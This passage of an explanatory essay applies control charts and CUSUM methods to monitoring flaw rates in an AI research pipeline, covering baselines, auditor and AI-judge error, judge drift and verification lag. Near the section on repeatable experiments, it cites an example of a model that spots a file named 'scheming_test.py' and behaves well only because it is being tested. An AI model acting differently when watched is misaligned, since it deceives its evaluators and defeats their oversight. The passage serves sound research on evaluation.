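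The experiment is small, and its agents did nothing like research. The number on the chart also depended on data from the whole run, including later steps, so the method would need changes before anyone could use it on a live system. The experiment does show clearly how stability can reduce accuracy, though. Helm and colleagues also ran a group whose agents didn't replace old answers with new ones. That group soon settled into a fixed state, which would be ideal for a control chart, but its accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, no better than chance.

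### Can baselines keep up with new models?

The cleanest remedy is to start a new baseline after every important change, but a baseline takes time to collect and new models appear often. Gray Swan's tracker has reports on five new models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. No pipeline would adopt all of them, but one that changed its model every three months would never complete a 25-week baseline.

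Even 25 weeks is short by some standards. Chang and Tong cite 20 to 30 groups of measurements as the usual advice, but Quesenberry wanted 100 groups, or almost two years of weekly audits, for control limits that perform as well as if the engineer knew the true values.

She can shorten the baseline by accepting a less precise one, or complete it sooner by paying for more audits. The table assumes a true flaw rate of 10%, independent reports and a cost of $500 per audit.

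| Audits in the baseline | Time at 100 a week | Time at 400 a week | Range of 95% of estimates | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4 weeks | 1 week | 7.1% to 12.9% | $200,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 weeks | 2.5 weeks | 8.1% to 11.9% | $500,000 |
| 2,500 | 25 weeks | about 6 weeks | 8.8% to 11.2% | $1.25 million |

With 400 audits, her estimate might easily be off by chance. If it is 7%, 15 flawed reports are enough to trigger a signal, and false alarms come about every 14 weeks. If it is 13%, a signal requires 24 flawed reports, and the chart takes about 80 weeks to detect a rise to 15%.

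Auditing every report for six weeks gives a much less precise baseline than spreading about the same number of audits over 25 weeks. If reports from the same week have a correlation of 0.05, 100 audits a week for 25 weeks are worth about 420 independent reports, while 400 audits a week for six weeks are worth only about 120.

Unlike a factory, an AI pipeline can rerun past work, so its operator can put questions from many earlier weeks through a new model in a few days. Mixing weeks removes the correlation between reports that comes from each week's topics, but not the correlation that comes from the model's own blind spots. The old questions also have to resemble the new ones. Auditors must still read the new reports, so their time limits how quickly this can be done.

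She should usually adopt a better model without waiting for the chart to become useful, even though this means she will often be working with a rough baseline. If a new model would cut the flaw rate from 10% to 3%, each week of waiting means 28 more flawed reports among the 400. After a rise to 15%, the chart prevents at most 20 flawed reports a week, and only if such a rise happens and she can reverse it.

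A rough baseline is good enough to catch large failures. Suppose a broken search tool pushes the flaw rate to 30%. Even if four weeks of audits gave an unlucky baseline estimate of 13%, the chart would signal in the first week about nine times in ten if the reports are independent. With a correlation of 0.05 between reports and an upper limit of 32%, that chance would be a little under half. A lasting rise from 10% to 15% is much harder to catch, and with a new model every three months, she would often replace the pipeline before the chart signaled.

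## Can the quality of a research output be measured well enough to plot?

People can measure research quality well enough to plot it when a computer can check the proof or someone can rerun the experiment. An audit that depends on judgement may miss so many flaws that the chart stays almost flat while the reports get much worse.

The chart plots the verdicts of an auditor who reads each report, because nobody can directly observe whether a report's conclusion is correct or how important it is.

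### Testing the gauge

Factories have a milder version of this problem. Before engineers trust an instrument, they carry out a measurement system analysis, which starts from the fact that independent variances add:

σ²(observed) = σ²(true) + σ²(measurement).

Measurement variance has two parts. Repeatability is the variation when one person measures the same item repeatedly, and reproducibility is the variation between people. To estimate both, an engineer might have three operators measure the same ten shafts three times each, without telling them which shaft is which.

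The better lathe's shafts have a standard deviation of 0.01 mm. If the micrometer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.001 mm, they account for about 1% of the variance in the readings. A common rule in the car industry is to reject a gauge if the standard deviation of its errors is more than 30% of the standard deviation of the readings. For this micrometer, the figure is 10%.

Reviewers' scores for research papers can contain a lot of measurement error. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, analysed about 6,000 review scores from the 2014 meeting of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. They split each score into the quality that all of a paper's reviewers recognised (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general leniency (0.24), and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper (1.27). Only the first describes the paper, so the other two count as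 measurement error. Together they make up 54% of the total variance, and their combined standard deviation is 74% of the total standard deviation.

Such a gauge measures a single paper poorly, but it can still work on a chart because individual opinions largely cancel in a weekly average. If 100 reviewers each score one paper a week on the NeurIPS scale, the weekly average has a standard deviation of 0.17 points. If one reviewer scores all 100 papers and a different reviewer takes over the next week, the standard deviation rises to 0.52, because each reviewer's leniency affects every score that week. The head of the pipeline should therefore share each week's reports among many auditors or keep the same auditors throughout.

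### Audits that miss flaws

For pass/fail verdicts, two error rates matter. Let p be the true flaw rate, s the share of serious flaws that auditors catch, and f the share of sound reports that they wrongly flag. The share of reports they flag is

ps + (1 − p)f.

Suppose the auditors catch 60% of serious flaws and wrongly flag 5% of sound reports. If 10% of reports are seriously flawed, the auditors flag 6% + 4.5% = 10.5% of reports. This is close to the true rate only because, in a typical sample of 100, the four flawed reports they miss nearly offset the four or five sound ones they wrongly flag.

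When the true rate rises to 15%, the share the auditors flag rises only to 13.3%. If a new model makes subtler mistakes and the auditors catch only 20% of the additional flaws, the share they flag rises to 11.3%.

The table shows how long the charts take to signal, assuming 100 independent audits a week. In the first two rows, each CUSUM is tuned to the rise in its own row and gives a false alarm about every 490 weeks. The third row uses the same CUSUM as the second.

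| Audits | Flagged before | Flagged after | CUSUM delay | p-chart delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10% | 15% | 4 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Catch 60% of flaws, wrongly flag 5% of sound reports | 10.5% | 13.3% | 11 weeks | 26 weeks |
| The same, but catch only 20% of the additional flaws | 10.5% | 11.3% | about 90 weeks | about 130 weeks |

In the last case, the pipeline would release about 1,800 extra flawed reports before the CUSUM signalled.

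If the head of the pipeline knows s and f, she can work backwards to the true rate:

p = (share flagged − f)/(s − f).

For a flagged share of 13.25%, this gives the correct flaw rate of 15%. The correction doesn't help the chart detect a change sooner, because dividing by 0.55 magnifies the random variation as much as the signal. It also underestimates the flaw rate when the additional flaws are subtler, because the formula assumes that the auditors still catch 60% of flaws. From a flagged share of 11.25%, she would estimate a flaw rate of 11.4%.

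A change in the auditors can look exactly like a change in the reports. If auditors start wrongly flagging 8% of sound reports instead of 5%, the flagged share rises to 13.2% even though the reports are no worse. Because nine in ten reports are sound, a one-point change in f, the share of sound reports wrongly flagged, moves the line nine times as far as a one-point change in s, the share of flawed reports correctly flagged.

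### How far do expert reviewers agree?

Finding s and f would require a master test like Deming's, but no such test exists for many research questions. Researchers have instead compared reviewers with each other.

In 2014, NeurIPS sent a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, compared with the 35% expected if both had chosen at random, and each again rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

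More recent evidence is similar. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and found that independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. *PRAIB* (2026) measured agreement between reviewers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.18 to 0.26 at NeurIPS and 0.32 to 0.37 at ICLR, another machine learning conference.

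Reviews at ICLR have become less informative. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) estimates that the correlation between two first-round reviews of the same paper fell from 0.27 for the 2023 conference to 0.19 for 2027. At least up to 2025, the reviewers weren't to blame, since the variance among reviews of the same paper fell slightly. But the variance between papers fell by a third, and any gauge is worse at separating items that are more alike. Reports that all come from one AI model may be more alike than conference papers by thousands of people, which would make them harder to rank.

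These reviewers were judging overall merit, including novelty and importance. It is easier to agree on errors. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time, but on how significant it was only 59.9% of the time. Part of the gap arises because they had two options for correctness and three for significance. An auditor looking for serious flaws has to judge both whether an error is real and whether it changes the report's main conclusion.

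Reviewers, like Deming's two hide graders, can agree and still be wrong. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the discussion that follows first reviews, in which reviewers mostly raise low scores. With 2024 data, the simulated discussion raised the correlation between reviewers from 0.17 to 0.27 but lowered the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% from 62.8% to 59.6%. The simulation left out anything reviewers learn from authors' replies, so real discussions may do better.

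Majority votes have a similar weakness. If three independent auditors each have a 60% chance of catching a flaw, a majority catches it 65% of the time. For a subtle flaw that each has a 20% chance of catching, a majority catches it only 10% of the time. Flagging a report whenever at least one auditor objects would catch the subtle flaw 49% of the time, but would also raise the share of sound reports wrongly flagged from 5% to 14%.

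### How many flaws do AI judges find?

AI judges are much cheaper than human auditors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) paid about 30 cents per paper to have GPT-5.5 review ten psychology papers. Researchers can also test an AI judge on papers with known errors, and so measure its catch rate more directly than a conference can measure that of its reviewers.

The catch rate has improved quickly. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of papers whose errors had led to a published correction or a retraction, and the best catch rate then was 21.1%. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems on 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them. Google's tool, which divides a paper into sections and examines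 each in depth, found 89.7%. The 2025 and 2026 results aren't directly comparable, because the earlier test was stricter than Google's, which accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. Because Google tested only 29 errors, its tool's true catch rate on such papers could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 96%.

Another approach is to plant errors in papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers and tested 12 AI reviewers. The table shows the share of errors found by three models, each with a one-sentence prompt and with detailed instructions.

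| Model | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, detailed prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

Skepthical, a system Zubeldia and colleagues built from several models, did best in astrophysics, with 70.6%. Models released since these tests probably find more.

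Which errors judges miss matters as much as how many they miss. In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 of 100 planted errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The other seven were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures. Litvak considered estimating how common each type of error is by dividing the number that judges find by the fraction they catch, but this doesn't work for a type that no judge catches.

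Flaws in an experiment's design are also hard to spot. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) added one flaw to a copy of each of 1,858 experiment designs from leading machine learning papers. When the best models were given both versions side by side, they picked the sounder one, regardless of order, in 78% to 79% of pairs. They sometimes chose the flawed version because it looked more detailed or followed common practice.

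An auditor normally sees only one version of a design. When the models scored designs separately, the best of them, Claude Opus 5, gave the sound version the higher score in 68.8% of pairs, against 50% for guessing. If the scores for sound and flawed designs follow normal distributions with the same spread, a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of sound designs would catch only about 17% of flawed ones, which is close to the worst case in the earlier table. But Ebadian and colleagues made the test hard by removing pairs that several models found easy. They also estimate, from a check by human experts, that 14% of the pairs have no clear flaw, so some of the apparent mistakes may have been reasonable.

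Wrongly flagged reports are a separate problem, and tests often don't count them, though Zubeldia and colleagues did. Skepthical raised 106 criticisms of 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, and the checkers (mostly other AI models) judged only 2.8% of them clearly false. That still leaves about seven arguable faults per paper. Failing every report with a valid criticism would fail nearly all of them, so a judge has to decide which faults are serious. Kim's experts agreed least on that question.

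Some judges report errors in almost everything they assess. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) found that one open model reported "clear errors" in more than 90% of the articles from six journals. If a judge flagged every seriously flawed report but also 90% of sound ones, a rise in the flaw rate from 10% to 15% would move the plotted share of flagged reports only from 91% to 91.5%.

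AI judges are often consistent. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of AI reviewers can disagree less than the NeurIPS committees did. Their agreement may partly reflect shared blind spots. In Kim and colleagues' study, the criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), AI and human reviewers flagged largely different paragraphs of the same papers. If the head of the pipeline replaced her human auditors with AI judges halfway through the year, she would therefore need a new baseline, even if both groups flagged 10% of reports.

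### Has the pipeline changed, or the judge?

Changing the model or the prompt can change an AI judge's catch rate by tens of percentage points, and a model provider may update its model without telling customers. The chart would then shift even though the reports had not changed.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested a way to tell whether a shift in scores comes from the outputs or the judge. A cheap AI judge scored every item in a stream of 1,200, and a stronger, more expensive judge scored about 30% of them. The strong judge also repeatedly scored items from a fixed reference set of 200 that people had already scored, at a rate of one for every five items in the stream. A change in the system that produces the stream can't affect the reference items, so if the gap between the strong judge's scores and the human scores on them shifts, the judge must have changed.

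Li uses a running bet to decide when a shift is real. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the gap has moved. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1%. In one dataset, each item had five scores, any of which could drift up or down, so Li ran ten bets and raised an alarm when any of them reached $100. This limits the chance of a false alarm to 10%, however long the monitoring lasts, whereas a CUSUM chart is certain to give one eventually.

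Li's method uses a similar bet to detect falling scores in the stream. If the reference alarm goes off first, or within a set number of items after the stream's alarm, the method attributes the change to the judge. Otherwise, it attributes the change to the system.

Li tried this on chatbot answers and on summaries, with two real changes to the judge. One was a switch to a newer, slightly more lenient model. The method detected the switch in all 60 runs with chatbot answers, typically about 500 items after it happened, and in 50 of 60 runs with summaries. It never attributed the change to the system, but this was partly guaranteed, because more lenient scores can't set off an alarm for falling scores.

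The other change was a stricter prompt, which makes the system look worse. With a waiting period of 300 items, the method flagged the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. In half of these runs the system had also got worse. The method is designed to flag only the judge when both have changed, so someone has to recalibrate the judge before they can tell whether the system has changed too.

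When nothing had changed, the reference alarm went off in 2 of 60 runs. Li compared this with the common practice of repeating an ordinary significance test on the latest scores after every new observation, which gave a false alarm in 75% of runs on chatbot answers.

The whole arrangement cost 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item. It was less reliable at detecting real deterioration in the system, which it correctly identified in 41 of 60 runs on chatbot answers and 56 of 60 on summaries. Saving money on reference items made it much worse at identifying changes in the judge. With only 50 reference items and one re-scored for every 20 items, it wrongly attributed 48 of 60 simulated changes in the judge to the system on chatbot answers.

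The head of the pipeline could copy this design by having a cheap judge read all 400 reports, auditing 100 closely, and regularly giving the auditors reference reports to check. Most of the reference reports should be sound, because the chart is so sensitive to wrongly flagged reports. At 400 reports a week, 500 items would take about nine days, though pass/fail verdicts would probably take longer because they carry less information than Li's scores. Human auditors would need new reference reports each time, because they would recognise old ones.

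### What reference items can't fix

Reference items show only whether the judge still agrees with the people who labelled them. If those people all missed the same flaw and labelled some flawed reports as sound, a judge that also misses it will appear accurate, and a better judge that finds it will appear to have drifted. Li acknowledges that labels also go out of date if standards change, and suggests that people relabel the items from time to time, though this helps only if the new labels are better than the old.

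A fixed reference set also can't include mistakes that nobody had seen when it was built. Suppose a new model makes subtler errors, and the judge catches only 20% of them. It still catches 60% of the errors in the old reference reports, so the reference alarm doesn't go off, while the main chart barely moves. The head of the pipeline could add new reference reports by having several experts examine a few recent reports for much longer than a normal audit allows, though she would still miss any flaw they all overlook.

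Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that alignment research has many flaws of this kind. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, which people can do without being able to define a bus exactly. But on others, they argue, human judgement is systematically wrong.

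Researchers can't check whether an advanced AI system is safe by putting it in a position to cause serious harm and waiting to see what it does. They have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of its honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the system. If reviewers share a mistaken view of a test, they will all approve the reports that depend on it. A gauge study will then show little measurement error, because it measures only how much verdicts vary. Adding more reviewers who share the mistake reduces random error but does not correct the mistake.

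The paper's evidence is mostly historical. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. This example shows that a whole field can share an error, but not how often. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually corrects such errors through testing and revision. They think alignment research may not get the same chance, since the first clear sign of a mistake could be harm from a system that a company has already released.

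Nobody has measured how often reviewers are wrong on these tasks, and doing so would require a more reliable source of answers than the reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using problems that researchers solved after an AI model's training cutoff, or tasks that experts can judge and novices can't. Such experiments would measure how often reviewers catch errors, but only on questions that someone has settled, and reviewers' judgement may be worse on unsettled ones.

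### Proofs and experiments that others can repeat

The argument is much weaker for mathematics. Lean gives the same answer every time and on every computer, so almost all the remaining measurement error comes from the human check that the formal statement matches the report's claim.

Ordinary written proofs are harder to check. Google's tool has a high catch rate, 89.7%, but AI judges also raise many false objections to mathematics. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, the checkers rejected 30% of the mathematical criticisms that the leading systems made of astrophysics papers and 67% of those they made of machine learning papers.

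Letting a judge run calculations helps it find errors. With the same detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers by reading alone, and 91% when it could also write and run code. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that AI research in general works best on structured tasks that something outside the model can check.

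When an experiment can be repeated, auditors can do something close to a factory gauge study. Suppose a report includes the claim that a new training method raises a model's accuracy by two percentage points. Someone can run the experiment ten times with different random starting points to measure repeatability, and a second team can write its own code to measure reproducibility. If the improvement varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 0.16 points, so an auditor can say with some confidence whether the improvement is real.

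An experiment can give the same result every time and still not support the report's conclusion. In about one in five of the flawed designs in *Tampered ML*, the experiment changes something else along with the factor under test. If the new training method also gets more data than the old one, the improvement may appear in every run even if the method did not cause it.

Bowkis and colleagues give an example from alignment research. An AI agent designs a test of whether a model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py". A model that sees the file name may detect that it is being tested and behave well. The test could then give the same reassuring result each time it is repeated, and a chart of failed replications would not reveal the flaw.

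## What happens when errors come to light months later?

If errors take months to come to light, the pipeline releases bad reports until then, and no chart can shorten the wait. Earlier sections assumed that auditors reach a verdict by the end of the week. When only a failed replication can expose a flaw, the verdict on this week's reports may arrive half a year later or never.

### Two delays

The verification lag is the time between producing a result and learning reliably whether it was right. The chart's own delay starts only when verdicts on the affected reports begin to arrive. The number of reports released between a change and the alarm is therefore

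output per week × (verification lag + chart delay).

Suppose it takes 26 weeks to find out whether a report has a serious flaw, and a new prompt raises the flaw rate from 10% to 15% today. The pipeline releases 400 × 26 = 10,400 reports before any evidence of the change reaches the chart. With 100 verdicts a week, the CUSUM then takes another 4.3 weeks to signal, which brings the total to about 12,100. About 600 of those reports have a serious flaw because of the new prompt, compared with about 86 if verdicts were immediate.

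The lag also makes the choice of chart less important. The p-chart takes about nine weeks to signal, twice as long as the CUSUM, but with the lag included, the totals are 35 weeks for the p-chart and 30 for the CUSUM.

The table shows what happens if the pipeline becomes ten times as productive. The interval between false alarms is about 490 weeks in every row.

| Reports a week | Verdicts a week | Lag | Chart delay | Reports released before the alarm |
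|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 26 weeks | 4.3 weeks | 12,100 |
| 4,000 | 100 | 26 weeks | 4.3 weeks | 121,000 |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 26 weeks | 0.6 weeks | 106,000 |

If verdicts increase along with output, the chart's delay shrinks to about four days. But some experiments still take six months to repeat, and the faster pipeline releases 104,000 reports in that time.

When the lag is long, the process can also change before the alarm. If the pipeline gets a new model every three months, an alarm in week 30 concerns a model that the operators have already replaced twice. If the cause is still there and the head of the pipeline fixes it, she has to wait another 26 weeks for the first evidence that the fix worked.

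### How long errors take to surface

Retractions provide the most data on real lags, because the original paper and the retraction notice are both dated. The table combines figures from *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026), *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026), *Unraveling Retraction Dynamics in COVID-19 Research* (2024), *Retractions in Rheumatology*, and *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024*.

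| Retracted papers | Time from publication to retraction |
|---|---|
| Published by IEEE, an engineering society | 41 days (median) |
| On COVID-19 | 8 months (mean) |
| Published by Elsevier | 18 months (median) |
| In rheumatology | 18 months (median) |
| In nursing | 20 months (mean) |
| In biomedicine, retracted since early 2024 | 2.7 years (median) |
| Published by PLoS | 4.3 years (median) |

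At 400 reports a week, a lag of 2.7 years means about 56,000 reports.

Many retractions are for misconduct, whereas the pipeline's flaws may mostly be honest mistakes. In rheumatology, retraction took a median of 13 months for papers with data errors and 18 months for misconduct. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) cites older studies that also found mistakes surfaced sooner than misconduct, after about two years. In nursing, honest errors took longer, averaging 2.3 years compared with 1.4 for misconduct, but mass retractions in 2023 of papers from the year before lowered the misconduct average.

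Replication can take even longer. In 2015, a large group of psychologists reported on their attempts to repeat 100 studies published in 2008. Fewer than half of the results held up.

Much of any lag is time spent waiting for someone to look for errors. IEEE searches for bad papers, which probably helps explain its lag of 41 days. The head of the pipeline could pay a team to replicate 20 randomly chosen reports every week, with results in two weeks. With so few verdicts, the CUSUM would take about 15 weeks to signal at the same rate of false alarms. Including the two-week wait for results, she would need about 17 weeks, much less than the 30 she needs with 100 verdicts a week that arrive half a year late.

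Retraction dates can also mislead. *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* examined 335 retracted articles related to AI. Journals retracted 155 of them in 2023, and more than 80% came from special issues, which publishers often investigate as a group. A chart of these retractions by date would show a spike in 2023, even though the largest number of the papers came out in 2022.

### Errors nobody has found

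All of these lags, including the 2.7-year median, come from errors that someone found. If fewer than half of all serious flaws ever come to light, the lag for all serious flaws has no finite median.

Recent papers also distort the figures. A paper from 2024 will have been in print for at most three years by the end of 2026, so if it has a flaw that takes ten years to surface, its retraction isn't in the data yet. Newer papers therefore seem to get caught faster. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* found a strong negative correlation (−0.56) between a paper's year of publication and its time to retraction, which this effect alone could produce. The effect may also explain part of the short lag for COVID-19 papers, which were all recent when researchers counted them.

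Retractions are even less informative in machine learning. *Position* (2025), which proposes that conferences set up a track for refutations, points out that the largest conferences generally have no process for correcting or removing a flawed paper after accepting it.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for errors in 2,500 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at the ICLR and NeurIPS conferences and in the journal TMLR. The checker reported at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers. Human reviewers confirmed 83% of the 316 reported mistakes they examined, large and small. The checker found only 60% of the errors that the researchers had planted in other papers.

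A "substantive" error here need not be a serious flaw. For example, one paper overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold, which could confuse readers without changing the main result. In just under three years, journals retracted 0.04% of the 10.5 million biomedical papers that Mohasel Arjomandi followed. The rate of substantive errors is several hundred times higher, though the fields differ and many mistakes don't deserve a retraction.

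Finding an error doesn't undo its effects, either. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) sampled 400 retracted papers at random and found that 53% had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. It also checked 145 retracted papers in a collection of scientific texts used to train language models. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. If the pipeline's agents read earlier reports, the head of the pipeline has to trace the 12,100 reports released before the alarm and also the reports that relied on the flawed ones.

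### Charting deaths after surgery

Hospitals have charted delayed outcomes for decades. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) covers 6,994 heart operations at one British centre between 1992 and 1998. The outcome was death within 30 days, which followed 461 of the operations (6.6%).

Using the first two years of data, Steiner and colleagues estimated that patients' risk of death ranged from 2.5% to 86%. They then scored each patient with the same CUSUM formula that the pipeline could use to adjust for difficult questions, set to detect a doubling of the odds of death. The death of a lowest-risk patient adds 0.67 to the total, but the death of a patient with a high risk score adds only 0.26.

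Without the adjustment, the chart signalled that trainees were doing unusually well and that one experienced surgeon was doing badly. The adjustment removed both signals. The trainees got the easier patients, and if an operation went wrong, a senior surgeon took over and the case went on the senior surgeon's record.

With no change in performance, the chart gives a false alarm about every 9,600 patients. If the odds of death double, it signals after 215 patients on average. The centre did about 1,000 operations a year, so this takes about 11 weeks, or nearly 16 including the 30-day lag. By then the surgeons have done about 300 operations.

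A simpler chart adds up observed deaths minus expected deaths. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) recommends this kind of plot as one surgeons can read without statistical training. But when Steiner and colleagues turned it into a CUSUM with the same rate of false alarms, it took 485 patients to detect the doubling.

### Counting patients before the outcome is final

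A 30-day lag is manageable, but a hip implant may fail years after the operation. Many monitoring schemes use failure within one year as the outcome and wait a full year before counting a patient. This wastes information, because they could count an implant that fails in its second week as soon as it fails.

Simply counting failures as they happen doesn't work, since a hospital that does more operations will have more failures. A survival-time CUSUM solves this by comparing failures with the number expected, given how many implants are in place and for how long. To test whether the failure rate has risen by a factor R, it tracks

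N ln R − (R − 1)E,

where N is the number of failures so far and E is the number expected at the normal rate. As in any CUSUM, the total can't fall below zero. For a doubling, each failure adds 0.69, and the total drifts down between failures as E grows. Every patient counts from the day of the operation.

In *CGR-CUSUM*, Gomon, Nelissen and colleagues (2022) tried two survival-time charts on hip replacements at 97 Dutch hospitals. A CUSUM that waited for one-year outcomes generally signalled a year later than these charts. One of the two charts was new and estimated the size of the increase in the failure rate from the data, so nobody had to guess it in advance. The researchers had to cap the estimate at six times the normal rate, because otherwise a single implant that failed within a day or two was almost always enough to cause an alarm. The survival-time charts also didn't flag the same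 hospitals as the one-year methods, and because nobody knew the hospitals' true failure rates, the comparison can't show which methods were right.

The same method could detect a rise in the pipeline's serious-flaw rate much sooner. Suppose readers eventually find every serious flaw, at an even pace over the 26 weeks after release. A chart that uses only final verdicts on each week's 400 reports would signal a rise to 15% after about 27 weeks. A survival-time chart needs to accumulate about 58 expected flaws to reach a threshold of 6.3, which takes about nine weeks if it follows only the reports released since the change. About 3,500 reports would then be released before the alarm, instead of about 10,800.

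This calculation depends on knowing how quickly flaws normally surface. Suppose the new prompt raises the flaw rate to 15% but also makes flaws subtler, so they take up to 52 weeks to surface instead of 26. For the first 26 weeks, readers would find 25% fewer flaws in the new reports than in old reports of the same age, so the chart would show an improvement even though the reports had become worse.

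### Could a chart have caught Harold Shipman?

Harold Shipman was an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 of his patients before his arrest in 1998. He signed death certificates himself. Statisticians later used the dates of his patients' deaths to work out when a control chart would have raised an alarm.

*Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports that a risk-adjusted CUSUM could in theory have detected the family doctor Harold Shipman at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest. Families and officials knew of each death within days, so the verification lag was short. The long delay arose because health authorities had never compiled death rates for individual family doctors.

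The date of the alarm also depends heavily on the baseline. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) puts the alarm for Shipman in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the doctors he is compared with. *Could maths have caught Shipman?* (Thomas, 2003) reports that about ten more of his patients died each year than expected in the early 1990s, and nearly 40 more in 1998.

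A team at Imperial College London then tested the idea on 1,009 family doctors, using deaths from 1993 to 1999. Twelve doctors set off the alarm, and Shipman was one of them. The other 11 had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. If the same share of England and Wales's 27,000 family doctors set off false alarms, investigators would have to look into about 300 innocent doctors. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend such charts only as a first screen, followed by a cautious investigation.

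The case also shows that counting can reveal what individual checks miss. A doctor examining one of the certificates would have seen an elderly patient and a plausible cause of death. But a comparison with other local doctors gave an estimate of 224 excess deaths among patients over 64, almost exactly the number of victims of that age whom the public inquiry later confirmed. A chart of research outcomes might similarly reveal a problem that auditors miss in individual reports, if the outcomes eventually become known.

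### What research lacks

In medicine, the outcome usually becomes known. Thirty days after an operation, for example, doctors can agree on whether the patient is alive. A research report has no fixed date by which it will have been confirmed or refuted, and when a replication fails, researchers may argue for years about whether the original result was wrong or the replication was badly done.

A survival-time chart counts each week without a reported failure as weak evidence of good quality. This is reasonable for hip implants, because the Dutch register covers more than 95% of hip and knee operations and hospitals report failures to it. But a research report may go unchallenged either because it is correct or because nobody has read it carefully.

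When a chart counts the flaws that readers find, rising output can make its results misleading. Suppose the pipeline produces ten times as many reports for the same number of readers. Each report then gets about a tenth of the attention, and readers may find far fewer flaws per report even if the true flaw rate hasn't changed. The chart would move down, and this drop could hide a real increase in flaws. The head of the pipeline can avoid this by choosing reports at random and checking each one at a fixed age, such as 26 weeks, whether or not anyone has complained.

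### Early indicators

She could also chart something she can measure immediately and hope it predicts the final outcome. Possible indicators include whether a report's code runs a second time, whether its references exist, or how often a cheap AI judge objects to the report.

Some research-integrity checkers already look at whether a paper cites retracted work. Mohasel Arjomandi tested this indicator on 10.5 million biomedical papers, using the information available in January 2024, then checked which ones journals went on to retract by October 2026. Among papers from the same journal and year, those that cited retracted work had about three times the odds of retraction.

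Counting references to retracted work was still a poor way to pick out bad papers. Journals retracted only nine of the 1,000 papers with the most such references, and 84% of the papers they retracted had none. Many of the highest-scoring papers were reviews, which cite a lot of work of every kind and are hardly ever retracted. Leaving out reviews raised the number of retractions from nine to 22.

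A chart only has to detect a change in the overall rate, which is easier. Suppose an indicator flags 25% of seriously flawed reports and 10% of sound ones, which is also a threefold difference in odds. When the flaw rate rises from 10% to 15%, the flagged share rises only from 11.5% to 12.25%. Even if she can apply the indicator to all 400 reports, a CUSUM tuned to this change takes about 28 weeks to signal, so she would do almost as well to wait for the final verdicts, which take 30. With an indicator that flags 60% of flawed reports and 5% of sound ones, the CUSUM would need less than four weeks.

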